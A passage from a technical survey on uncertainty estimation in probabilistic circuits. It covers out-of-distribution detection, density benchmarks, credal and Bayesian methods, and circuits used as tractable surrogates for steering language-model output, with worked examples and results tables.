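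These formulas don't include the number of training examples, so two circuits with identical weights get identical uncertainty, even if one was trained on 100 images and the other on a million. That is odd for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate. Bayesian methods that put a distribution on the weights do account for the amount of data.

### How much the remedy helped

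Ventola and colleagues compared the methods over all thresholds by plotting the percentage of unfamiliar images flagged at each threshold and measuring the area under the curve. The neural networks in the table are a small fully connected network and LeNet, an early image network. "Sampled dropout" means 100 random passes per image.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
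| Circuit, tractable dropout inference | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit, sampled dropout | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Fully connected network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Fully connected network, sampled dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, sampled dropout | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

The remedy more than doubled the circuit's scores and came within about four points of sampled dropout, using one pass instead of 100. But the plain circuit did worse than the plain fully connected network, and with dropout the network still did better on two of the three datasets. Exact inference gave the circuit no visible advantage on this task.

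The area scores count only the unfamiliar images, so a model that was unsure about everything would score close to 100. The error rates at a single threshold are more informative. At an entropy threshold of 0.6, the circuit with dropout inference wrongly rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and missed 10.2% of the LSUN images. Both error rates were less than half those of the plain circuit at its own best threshold.

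Even so, these error rates would be a nuisance in practice. If 10 of 1,000 incoming images showed unfamiliar scenes, the system would catch about 9 of them but also raise about 131 false alarms.

The researchers also tested more gradual changes by rotating MNIST digits from 0° to 90° in steps of 5° and applying 15 kinds of corruption to SVHN, such as frost, noise and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. On the rotated digits, entropy started rising at smaller angles and climbed higher with dropout inference than with the plain circuit, while accuracy was the same. On SVHN, entropy under dropout inference rose with the severity of most corruptions, and for some of them, including Gaussian noise, accuracy held up better than the plain circuit's. Entropy barely increased for zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, but accuracy barely fell either, so there was little reason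 for greater uncertainty.

### From detection to calibration

Entropy should rise on harder images, but a rise doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Suppose a circuit classifies 70% of heavily rotated digits correctly. If dropout inference lowers its average confidence from 0.95 to 0.4, the circuit goes from overconfident to underconfident, and its calibration error grows from 0.25 to 0.3. The rotation and corruption experiments had correct labels, so the researchers could have compared confidence with accuracy directly, but they reported accuracy alongside entropy.

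Calibration error wouldn't mean much for the unrelated photographs. Every digit label is wrong, so accuracy is zero, but a classifier with ten labels must give at least one label a probability of 0.1 or more. Its calibration error therefore can't go below 0.1 unless it can reject images.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiments or a calibration error for tractable dropout inference. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include an uncertainty-based baseline of this kind in their tests on whole batches of data, and say that detecting unfamiliar data with circuits has had comparatively little attention. Another recent paper, *Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues), returns to judging the input instead of the label, computing exact p-values for the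 hypothesis that an input belongs to the distribution a circuit has learned.

Direct measurements of sampled dropout in neural networks are mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) applied it to a network that classifies graphs of brain connections, with 200 passes per case. The network was 80% accurate but had a calibration error of 0.127, mostly because it was overconfident when its confidence was above 0.85. Predictions varied little between passes even when the network made serious mistakes.

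*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that dropout improved calibration in language models answering mathematics questions. But the results were sensitive to the dropout rate, and the researchers chose a separate rate for each pair of model and dataset. Tractable dropout inference removes the need for repeated passes, but someone still has to choose the rate.

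## Goodness-of-fit experiments: how closely circuits match real data

A density score tests a circuit's whole distribution, rather than one label per image as in a classification experiment. It measures how much probability the circuit gives to real images or text it did not see in training. Circuits have improved a lot on this measure since 2022 but are still well behind neural models on natural images.

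### Density scores on images

Researchers usually report the average negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of values D in each data point:

bits per dimension = −(1 / D) × average of log₂ Q(x)

Lower scores are better. ImageNet32, a standard collection of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, has D = 3,072. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a model that assigned every possible image the same probability would score exactly 8.

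*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best circuit score on ImageNet32 without losing colour information. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) nearly matches it with a smaller circuit and more careful training.

| Model | Type | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPC | Circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
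| Shao and Liu | Circuit | 4.64 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP | Normalizing flow | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow | Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM | Diffusion model | 3.72 | 3.40 |

The neural models in the table date from 2017 to 2021, and the circuits from 2025 and 2026 still score worse than the 2017 flows. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports state-of-the-art neural scores on the same photographs, so the current gap is probably wider than the table shows.

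Many published circuit scores look better than these because they use a lossy colour transform, which merges some similar colours before training and so leaves fewer possible images to spread the probability over. The same method from Zhang and colleagues scores 4.01 with the lossy transform and 4.62 without it. Comparing the 4.01 with Glow's 4.09 would wrongly suggest that the circuit fits photographs better. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), which introduced the training software PyJuice, reports 4.33 and warns that lossy scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original colours.

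### What a gap in bits means

The unknown entropy of the true distribution adds the same amount to every model's score, so the gap between two scores is the gap between the models' KL divergences. The best circuit and the diffusion model differ by 0.90 bits per dimension, or about 2,765 bits per image. The diffusion model's own divergence can't be negative, so the circuit's must be at least about 2,765 bits. (Diffusion scores are upper bounds, so the true difference could be larger.)

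Pinsker's inequality is uninformative for a divergence this large, but the total variation distance is almost certainly close to 1. The diffusion model gives some images at least 2²⁰ times the probability that the circuit gives them. The diffusion model's probabilities for all such images add up to at most 1, so the circuit's add up to at most 2⁻²⁰, which is just under one in a million. The average gap of 2,765 bits strongly suggests that most real photographs are among these images. If so, the circuit gives a total probability of less than one in a million to a set that contains most real photographs.

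This still doesn't show that the circuit's conditional probabilities are miscalibrated. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues cut each ImageNet32 image into 16 patches, and Shao and Liu cut it into four quadrants. Both treated the pieces as independent. Suppose such a circuit modelled every piece perfectly. Asked how likely a pixel in the bottom left is to be dark given the top left, it would return the overall frequency of dark pixels at that spot, whatever the top left showed. Its answer would be calibrated but uninformative, like that of the forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning. Neither study measured calibration separately.

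### Density scores on text

Circuits come closer to diffusion models on text than on images, at least when the text is modeled one character at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested a hidden Markov model, a type of circuit in which a chain of hidden states produces the text, on Text8, a benchmark with 27 characters (the letters and the space). It scored 1.57 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for an earlier version, 1.80 for the better of two normalizing flows and at most 1.47 for the best diffusion model they listed. The gap of 0.10 bits between the circuit and the diffusion model adds up to about 26 bits over the benchmark's 256-character passages. On average, the circuit gives each correct character about 7% less probability than the diffusion model.

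The gap was much wider for predicting word fragments from a vocabulary of 8,192. The circuit had a perplexity of 190, against at most 40 for the diffusion model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per fragment, so on average the circuit gave the correct fragment a probability almost five times lower. But the circuit was far faster, generating a 256-character passage in 0.017 seconds, while one of the diffusion models took 3.6 seconds.

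Neither comparison included a standard autoregressive language model. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with small Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and found two structural reasons why circuits perform worse.

First, a circuit predicts the next word by taking a weighted average of a limited number of fixed word distributions, so it can never be more certain of a word than the most certain of those distributions is. A Transformer adds up scores and converts them into probabilities, which makes sharp predictions easier. When Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it roughly matched a two-layer Transformer on a small collection of text, but not on a larger one. However, the modified model is no longer an ordinary circuit, and it generally can't compute exact marginals,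 which are the reason for using a circuit.

The second reason is that a circuit's graph fixes in advance which groups of words it combines, whereas a Transformer's groupings depend on the text. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap was much smaller when the dependencies in the data matched the circuit's structure, and that circuits did much worse when the dependencies varied.

### Distillation and scaling

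By 2022, making circuits larger barely improved their fit to data. In *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022) attributed this to the training methods, since a larger circuit can represent every distribution a smaller one can. Each sum node acts like a hidden switch between its inputs, and a large circuit has so many switches that training rarely makes good use of them all.

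To fix this, they had a neural network suggest the settings. For text, they ran 32-token passages through BERT, a neural language model that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. They grouped passage endings with similar numbers into clusters and used the cluster as the hidden state at that position. Once every hidden state has a value, a simple formula gives the best weights. They then continued training from those weights on the text alone. The distilled models kept improving as they grew from 128 to 1,250 hidden states, while models that started from random weights levelled off.

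On ImageNet32, with the lossy transform, distillation lowered the score from 4.82 to 4.39, and a later version that trained separate circuits for small patches reached 4.06. Liu and colleagues described their circuits as competitive with some flows and variational autoencoders, but the lossy transform probably favored the circuits in that comparison. *Distillation of a tractable model from the VQ-VAE* (2025) derives a tractable model from an image autoencoder and uses it to estimate densities and fill in missing parts of images.

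Later work suggests that much of the benefit came from compensating for poor training. PyJuice speeds up training by processing nodes in blocks, and a plain circuit reached 4.33 because its developers could train it for longer and try more settings. *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025) introduced a training algorithm that clearly outperformed the alternatives on patches of ImageNet32. Shao and Liu then compared distillation with a simple way of choosing random starting weights. The random start gave a better final fit at five of the seven circuit sizes.

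Zhang and colleagues also started their image circuits from random weights, and used sparser connections to make them larger. In a standard layer with h hidden states, every sum node connects to every input, which takes about h² operations. They replaced each such layer with two sparse layers (Monarch matrices), which together take about 2h^1.5 operations, or 256 times fewer when h = 262,144. This let them increase their text model from about 33,000 hidden states to about 524,000.

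Increasing a circuit's size alone brings diminishing returns, even with good training. Shao and Liu split image patches into two parts in 563 different ways and measured the mutual information between the parts, which is how many bits one part reveals about the other. A circuit with h hidden states can capture at most log₂ h bits across such a split. With 2,048 states the limit is 11 bits, but the trained circuit captured only 3.62 on average. The mutual information in the real photographs is at least 8.37 bits, according to a neural estimate. Each doubling of the number of states added 0.23 bits.

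The circuit's graph therefore seems able to represent much more of the data's structure than the trained circuit captures. A good part of the misfit looks like learning error, but the 11-bit limit applies to each split separately, and one circuit may not be able to reach it on all splits at once.

### When the likelihood of an input misleads

A well-fitting circuit gives real data a high average likelihood, but an input with a high likelihood isn't necessarily familiar. In 2019, Nalisnick and co-authors reported that deep generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than the kind of data they were trained on, a result now known as the likelihood paradox. The circuits in the 2019 random-circuit experiments mostly avoided this problem on the datasets tested, but nothing in a circuit's structure rules it out.

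Suppose a circuit has a single product node over 1,000 pixels, each black with probability 0.9. The most probable image is all black, with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular image with 100 white pixels has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. Yet the circuit's samples nearly always have around 100 white pixels, because there are roughly 10¹⁴⁰ images with exactly 100 white pixels and only one that is all black. A batch of all-black images would look nothing like these samples but would have a far higher likelihood.

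One response is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This catches the black images, but very different images can have the same likelihood. An image whose 100 white pixels all sit in one corner has the same likelihood as one whose 100 white pixels are scattered, so the check misses it.

### A test that uses the whole circuit

Bhumika K and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the likelihood at many nodes, not only at the top. Each node covers some of the variables, so its value shows how well that part of the input fits. In the black-and-white example, a pixel's input node is 0.9 if the pixel is black and 0.1 if it is white, which averages 0.82 over the circuit's own samples. In a batch of images with white corners, the nodes for the corner pixels would average 0.1, clearly below 0.82, and all the others would average 0.9.

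The test takes a batch of T inputs and asks whether they could have come from the circuit's distribution. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean value μ of every chosen node under the circuit's distribution, and the covariance matrix Σ of those values.
2. Evaluate the circuit on each input in the batch and average the results to get a vector m.
3. Measure the distance between m and μ.
4. Reject the batch if the distance is above a threshold τ.

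Most tests of this kind estimate the first step from a sample of familiar data, but here the circuit computes it exactly. A node's mean value is the average of one small circuit over another, so computing it requires multiplying two compatible circuits. Each entry of the covariance matrix requires multiplying three. The exact computation requires structured decomposability and, in the current version, discrete variables. It is slow for large circuits but is only needed once, after training.

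The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is

τ² = [tr(Σ) + 1.645 × √(2 tr(Σ²))] / T

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the nodes' variances and tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries in Σ. The formula treats the squared distance as if it followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

We can try the test on the two-warnings circuit using a single node, the first component's input for light A. Its value is 0.1 when A is lit and 0.9 when it isn't. The circuit gives A a probability of 0.22 of being lit, so the node's mean is 0.724 and its variance is 0.110. For a batch of 100 machines, τ is 0.060. If A is lit on 35 of them, the batch average is 0.62. Its distance from the mean is 0.104, which is greater than τ, so the test rejects the batch.

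### Two false-alarm rates

Bhumika K and colleagues measured false alarms first on batches drawn from the trained circuit itself, then on held-out real data of the kind the circuit had learned. In the image experiments, each circuit learned black-and-white pictures of one handwritten digit from MNIST, either shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels or at the full 28 × 28. The team repeated each test 500 times.

| Batch size | 7 × 7, circuit's samples | 7 × 7, real digits | 28 × 28, circuit's samples | 28 × 28, real digits |
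|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| 200 | 6.5% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 35.1% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 17.8% | 6.1% | 82.3% |

The test rejects batches of the circuit's own samples slightly more often than the 5% target at every batch size in the table. The bell-curve approximation probably accounts for most of the excess, since it would give a rate of 6.8% with a single node. With the same exact means and thresholds, the test rejects 82.3% of the full-size batches of 1,000 real digits, even though they contain the kind of digit the circuit learned.

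The two columns differ only in where the data come from. Exact computation keeps the false-alarm rate near its target when the data come from the circuit's distribution, and misspecification causes the rest of the alarms. This agrees with the result that every circuit is calibrated on its own samples.

Even a small error in the circuit will eventually cause alarms if the batches are large enough, so the 82.3% doesn't measure how wrong the circuit is. As T grows, random variation in the batch average shrinks and the threshold shrinks with it, but the circuit's error stays the same. If light A is lit on 25% of machines instead of the 22% the circuit predicts, the single-node test would reject about 15% of batches of 100 and about 67% of batches of 1,000.

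These circuits were also small, with only four hidden states per variable. Their 28 × 28 samples look fragmented and noisy beside real digits, so larger circuits might do considerably better on MNIST. On photographs, even the largest circuits would fail a strong enough test. Given the density gap on ImageNet32, comparing the circuit's likelihood with the diffusion model's would usually distinguish a real photograph from one of the circuit's samples.

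### How well the test detects unfamiliar data

The test works well on small batches despite the misfit. With batches of ten full-size digits, it rejected 99.6% of those showing a different digit from the one the circuit had learned, and only 6.6% of those showing the same digit. A different digit is far enough from the circuit's distribution to detect with ten examples, while the circuit's own errors are too small to detect with so few.

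The researchers compared their method with four others, including the likelihood of the whole input and a score based on Ventola and colleagues' tractable dropout inference. All four also had false-alarm rates near 5% on the circuit's samples, but between 86% and 99.5% on full-size real digits in batches of 1,000. The false alarms on real digits therefore come from the circuits' poor fit rather than from one particular test.

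On five tabular datasets, such as census records and measurements from electric motors, the new test again rejected 17.8% of familiar batches of 1,000, while whole-input likelihood rejected 44.6%. The two methods differed most on positions from the game Connect-4, where each circuit learned positions with one outcome, such as a win, and the unfamiliar batches contained positions with another. At that batch size, whole-input likelihood rejected 76% of the familiar batches but only 34% of the unfamiliar ones, so reversing its decisions would have given better results. The new test rejected 25% of the familiar batches and 100% of the unfamiliar ones.

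### Finding which variables have changed

The squared distance is a sum of one term per node, so the test can also show where a batch differs from the circuit's distribution. Bhumika K and colleagues rank the nodes by discrepancy and look at which variables the top ones cover. When a circuit trained on zeros was tested on eights, the top nodes covered the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke that a zero lacks. For sixes, they covered the centre and the upper right.

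The researchers call these results cues to location, not causal explanations, because nodes can cover overlapping groups of variables. The evidence so far also consists of a few pictures and doesn't include a measurement of how often the highlighted region is correct.

Detection also depends on which nodes are used. In a separate comparison on the motor data, using the input nodes alone detected every faulty batch of 50, while using the sum nodes alone detected none. Across the five tabular datasets, combining input and sum nodes worked best, and adding the product nodes made detection worse.

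Two distributions can also differ while every chosen node has the same average, and the factory example comes close to this. The two-warnings circuit gives the correct distribution for each variable and each pair of variables, so all six of its input nodes have the same average under the circuit as on real machines. The only other node in the recommended set is the sum node at the top, which averages 0.353 on the circuit's samples and 0.346 on real machines. It would take many thousands of machines to detect that difference with the test, even though the circuit greatly underestimates the risk of failure when both lights are lit. Passing the test with a smaller batch is therefore weak evidence that a particular conditional probability is right.

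### Membership circuits

A system that has to judge one input at a time can't use a batch test. When tested on single digits at 7 × 7 pixels, the node-based test detected 42% of unfamiliar examples, compared with 50% for a test using the likelihood of the whole image.

Membership circuits, which Wittelsbach and co-authors presented at a 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing, address this case. As Bhumika K and colleagues describe the method, each node gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the input came from the circuit's distribution. The method combines these values from the bottom of the circuit upwards into a single p-value at the top.

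If that p-value is exact, 5% of the circuit's own samples will have p-values below 0.05. The share of familiar real inputs with p-values that low depends on how well the circuit fits, so anyone using the test as an alarm would have to measure that share on held-out data.

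## Circuits whose weights are uncertain: credal and Bayesian methods

A common way to learn a circuit is to group similar training cases into clusters and set each mixture weight to the fraction of cases in that cluster. The weight for a cluster of worn machines is 0.2 whether the algorithm puts 4 of 20 machines in it or 4,000 of 20,000. If their other numbers also match, the circuits learned from these two datasets give identical answers to every query, even though the weights learned from 20 machines could easily be far off.

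Two main kinds of methods track this difference. Credal methods let the weights range over a set, so a query returns a lower and an upper probability. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution on the weights, so a query returns a distribution over probabilities, known as a second-order probability. Unlike dropout inference, both can account for the number of training cases.

### Weights that range over a set

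*Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) keeps the graph of an ordinary circuit but lets the weights at each sum node take any values in a chosen convex set, provided they add up to 1. Each choice of weights gives an ordinary circuit. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any of these circuits gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

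One source for the sets is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which de Campos (2018), in *(Some) Machine Learning with (some) Imprecise Probabilities*, describes. If k of n cases fall in a cluster, the weight w satisfies

k / (n + s) ≤ w ≤ (k + s) / (n + s)

Here s is the number of imaginary extra cases. The lower bound is calculated with all of them outside the cluster, and the upper bound with all of them inside. With s = 1, 4 cases in the cluster out of 20 give a range of 0.190 to 0.238, and 4,000 out of 20,000 give 0.19999 to 0.20004.

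Missing data can also produce a range of estimates. In an example from de Campos, a poll covers three left-wing and three right-wing voters, but two of the right-wing voters refuse to answer. Ignoring them puts right-wing support at 1/4. Filling in their answers in every possible way gives a range of 1/6 to 1/2, which includes the true value of 1/2. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Levray and Belle, 2019) applies a similar idea to circuits by letting a case with missing values belong to several clusters.

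To see what a range does to the answers, suppose the weight of the second component in the two-warnings circuit can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25:

| Probability of failure | Lower | Original | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.118 | 0.14 | 0.163 |
| A lit | 0.299 | 0.336 | 0.365 |
| Both lit | 0.404 | 0.428 | 0.444 |

### Which bounds are easy to compute

If only one weight is uncertain, we can try both ends of its range. A large circuit may have millions of uncertain weights, but bounding the probability of a single event still takes only one pass per bound. Weights are never negative, so lowering the value of one node can't raise the value of any node above it. We can therefore compute each node's minimum from the minimums of the nodes below it. At a product node we multiply them, and at a sum node we solve a small linear program to find the allowed weights that make the weighted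 sum smallest.

Conditional probabilities are harder to bound, because the same weights appear in the numerator and the denominator. In the example above, the probability that A is lit and the machine fails has a lower bound of 0.057, and the probability that A is lit has an upper bound of 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.227, and dividing the upper bound of the first probability by the lower bound of the second gives 0.480. The interval from 0.227 to 0.480 is valid but almost four times as wide as the correct one, because the calculation sets the same weight to 0.15 in one part of the fraction and 0.25 in the other.

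Mauá and colleagues worked out when the exact bounds are tractable:

| Query | Any smooth and decomposable graph | Each internal node has at most one parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the probability of an event | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Bounds on a conditional average | NP-hard | Polynomial, for a function of one variable |
| Whether one label beats another for all allowed weights | coNP-complete | Polynomial, for a single class variable |

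In the right-hand column, a sum node affects the answer through only one path, so its weights can be chosen locally. If two parents share a node, the best value for it may be high for one parent and low for the other. Mauá and colleagues point out that most algorithms for learning a circuit's structure produce graphs without shared nodes. But random circuits and hidden Markov models have many shared nodes, so the positive results for conditional queries don't cover them.

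Looser bounds often take less computation. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) compiles a Bayesian network with imprecise probabilities into a credal circuit, then drops the requirement that certain weights be equal. This enlarges the set of allowed circuits, so the bounds remain valid but may be wider than necessary. The method was orders of magnitude faster than the best approximate methods, with comparable or better accuracy.

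### Whether fragile predictions are wrong

A classifier can use these sets to flag doubtful predictions. The usual approach mixes each set of weights w with an arbitrary alternative v:

(1 − ε)w + εv

The robustness of a prediction is the largest ε for which no choice of alternatives changes the label. The two-warnings circuit always predicts that a machine will keep working. If we let all of its weights vary, including the input probabilities, the robustness of that prediction is about 0.33 when neither light is on and 0.08 when both are on.

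Mauá and colleagues tested this measure on 70 handwritten images of each digit, using half for training and half for testing:

| Measure | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Median robustness | 0.0363 | 0.0029 |
| Highest robustness | 0.1524 | 0.0199 |
| Median gap between the two most probable labels | 0.0909 | 0.0880 |

Robustness separated correct from wrong predictions well, while the gap between the top two probabilities was almost useless. But the classifier was 99.31% accurate, so it made only two or three errors on the 350 test images in each random split. The same few odd-looking digits may account for most of the errors across splits.

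De Campos describes a larger experiment with 4,500 images of textures such as carpet and wood. The classifier was naive Bayes, which is equivalent to a very small circuit. Its label stayed the same under every allowed prior for 95% of the images, and it was 94% accurate on those. On the other 5% it was only 56% accurate, yet for half of them it gave its label a probability above 0.9. A rule that rejects low-probability labels would have missed that half. For the 5% of images whose label changed with the prior, the credal version returned an average of 2.4 possible labels, and the right one was among them 85% of the time.

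Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018), in *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, passed fragile predictions on to a second circuit. Accuracy generally improved across 46 standard datasets. Some of the gain probably came from the second circuit being better overall. On a soybean dataset, for example, the naive Bayes circuit alone was 20% accurate and the unrestricted circuit 76%. However, accuracy also rose when the two circuits were about equally good. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robustness Analysis of Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, report that robustness was also informative about accuracy for most-probable-state queries.

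These experiments are decent evidence that fragile predictions are more often wrong, but they aren't evidence about calibration, since none of them compared the lower and upper probabilities with how often events happened. Robustness to ε depends only on the circuit's weights, not on how much data they were learned from. The imprecise Dirichlet model accounts for the amount of data, because its range is the same as that of a mixture with ε = s / (n + s), which shrinks as n grows.

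### Distributions over weights

The standard Bayesian choice for the weights of a sum node is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For two weights, it is a beta distribution, and learning is done by counting. Starting from a uniform prior, observing 4 worn machines out of 20 gives the weight a mean of 0.227 and a standard deviation of 0.087. With 4,000 out of 20,000, the mean is 0.200 and the standard deviation is 0.003.

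This calculation assumes we know which machines are worn, but the circuit has no variable for wear. Any machine could belong to either component, so the exact posterior (the distribution of the weights given the data) averages over every way of assigning machines to components. There are about a million assignments for 20 machines, and for 20,000 machines the number of assignments has 6,021 digits.

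Peharz describes this as a conflict between Bayesian learning and tractability, and says that determinism resolves it. In a deterministic circuit, a complete data point determines the assignment, so the Bayesian averages have closed forms.

For other circuits, Trapp, Peharz and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks*, use Gibbs sampling, which repeats three steps:

1. Assign each training case to one branch at every sum node, at random but favouring branches that explain it well.
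2. Count the cases in each branch and draw new weights from the resulting Dirichlet distributions.
3. Reassign variables among the branches of the product nodes, which changes the structure of the circuit.

Trapp and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 rounds and averaged the predictions of 10,000 sampled circuits. The average fitted test data better than LearnSPN, a standard structure-learning algorithm, on 16 of 20 datasets. It was much worse on some of the others, including one of internet advertisements, where its average log-likelihood was −63.80, compared with −19.73 for LearnSPN. They didn't measure calibration. *Top-Down Bayesian Posterior Sampling for Sum-Product Networks* (2024) develops a different sampler, which proposes an assignment for each case and then accepts or rejects it.

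### Means and covariances instead of samples

*Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) avoids sampling and tests the uncertainty estimates directly. Its circuits come from logic programs, so their structure is known, and each uncertain input probability has a beta distribution learned from complete observations. Working up through the circuit, the algorithm computes a mean for every node and the covariances between nodes. Sums are straightforward, and products use a first-order Taylor approximation.

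The covariances matter most for conditional queries. Let X be the probability of the query together with the evidence, and Y the probability of the evidence alone. The conditional probability is X / Y, and its variance is approximately

Var[X / Y] ≈ Var[X] / E[Y]² + E[X]² Var[Y] / E[Y]⁴ − 2 E[X] Cov[X, Y] / E[Y]³

X and Y depend on many of the same inputs, so they tend to rise and fall together, and the last term accounts for this. Cerutti and colleagues compute X and Y in one pass by adding a second "shadow" circuit that duplicates only the nodes whose values differ between the two.

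In one of their examples, a neighbour calls about an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake could have set off. The probability of a burglary given the call has a mean of 0.357 and a standard deviation of about 0.23, whereas an ordinary circuit would return only the mean.

They tested the method on a standard problem about smoking habits among friends. Over 1,000 simulated runs, they compared the error that the method predicted for its own probabilities with the actual error:

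| Observations | Actual error | Predicted error | Predicted error, ignoring covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.141 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.071 |

The errors are root mean squares. The method's confidence intervals also contained the true probability about as often as they should in this problem and in three Bayesian networks. On the first of those networks, with 100 observations, a method based on credal intervals predicted an error of 0.077 when the actual error was 0.056. A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of representing imprecise beliefs, was overconfident and predicted an error of 0.026 when the actual error was 0.060.

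These are the best coverage results for circuits with uncertain weights, but the test conditions favoured the method. Cerutti and colleagues drew the true probabilities from a uniform distribution, used a uniform prior and gave the method the correct structure. Exact Bayesian inference is guaranteed to have the right average coverage under those conditions, for much the same reason that every circuit is calibrated on its own samples. The experiment therefore shows that the approximations are good, but not how well the method works with a wrong prior or structure.

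### When the structure is wrong

In the factory example, 62.8% of machines with both lights lit fail, but the two-warnings circuit gives a failure probability of 0.428. Even if its mixture weight can be anything from 0 to 1, that probability only ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. Letting the input probabilities vary too can widen the interval enough to include 0.628, but with the original mixture weight, the second component's failure probability would have to reach about 0.74 instead of 0.5. Even then, the graph can't represent the whole true distribution.

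More data makes this problem harder to see. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. For the two-warnings graph, the posterior would concentrate on weights that still give wrong answers to some queries, and the reported uncertainty about those answers would be close to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) treats a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as meaningful only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

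One can average over structures too, as Trapp and colleagues do. If one of the candidate graphs can represent the true distribution, the posterior will tend to favour it as data accumulate, though this can take a while. The data would typically favour the true distribution over the two-warnings circuit by a factor of only about 2 with 20 machines, and around 10¹⁶ with 1,000.

The average of 10,000 sampled circuits is itself a circuit, so its marginals and conditionals are still exact, but it is about 10,000 times as large as one sample and takes correspondingly more computation to evaluate. It also generally loses determinism, because several sampled circuits give the same state a positive probability. Sampling is limited to structures allowed in advance. Trapp and colleagues fixed the overall layout of sums and products and sampled only which variables went where.

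*SymCircuit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that proposes circuit structures. It measures structural uncertainty by how much the sampled circuits vary in the probability they give an input. In its experiment with 16,181 training cases and about 40 free weights, uncertainty about the weights was negligible, but it could be much larger in a circuit with millions of weights trained on the same data. If every sampled structure gives an input the same wrong probability, the measured structural uncertainty is zero.

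## Circuits as stand-ins for a language model

A company running a chatbot may want to know, partway through a reply, how likely the rest is to be toxic or break a rule. To estimate this, a circuit has to model the chatbot's output rather than data such as machine records or photographs. Since 2023, researchers have trained circuits on text produced by a language model and used them to estimate such probabilities. They have mostly used the estimates to steer the language model, which requires less accuracy than predicting what it would do without steering.

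### A sum over every continuation

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Write x for the text so far, y for a possible continuation and α for the event of interest. The probability of the event is

P(α | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × P(α | x, y)

The last factor is 0 or 1 for a strict rule, such as "the reply must contain the word 'refund'", and can be anything in between for a judgement such as toxicity.

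GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10¹⁵⁰ possible continuations of 32 tokens, and no efficient general method exists for adding up the probabilities of those in which a given event occurs. Sampling continuations gives an estimate, but it is slow to repeat at every step of a reply and needs many samples if the event is rare.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, computed the sum with a different model, for which it is tractable. Their method, GeLaTo, samples text from the language model and trains a hidden Markov model on the samples. In this kind of circuit, the hidden state at each position determines the probabilities of the token there and of the next hidden state. Maximizing the likelihood of the samples is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the language model and the hidden Markov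 model.

Such a surrogate has an advantage over a circuit trained on patient records because the language model can generate as much training data as the available compute allows. A shortage of data therefore need not limit the surrogate, but its structure and training still do.

### The backward recursion by hand

A chain with two hidden states, "calm" and "heated", is enough to show the calculation. Calm text stays calm at the next word with probability 0.9, and heated text stays heated with probability 0.7. A word is an insult with probability 0.01 in the calm state and 0.2 in the heated state. We want the probability that none of the next three words is an insult.

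Let B_k(z) be the probability of no insult in the next k words if the current state is z. To get it, we average over the next state:

B_k(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) × P(no insult | z′) × B_{k−1}(z′)

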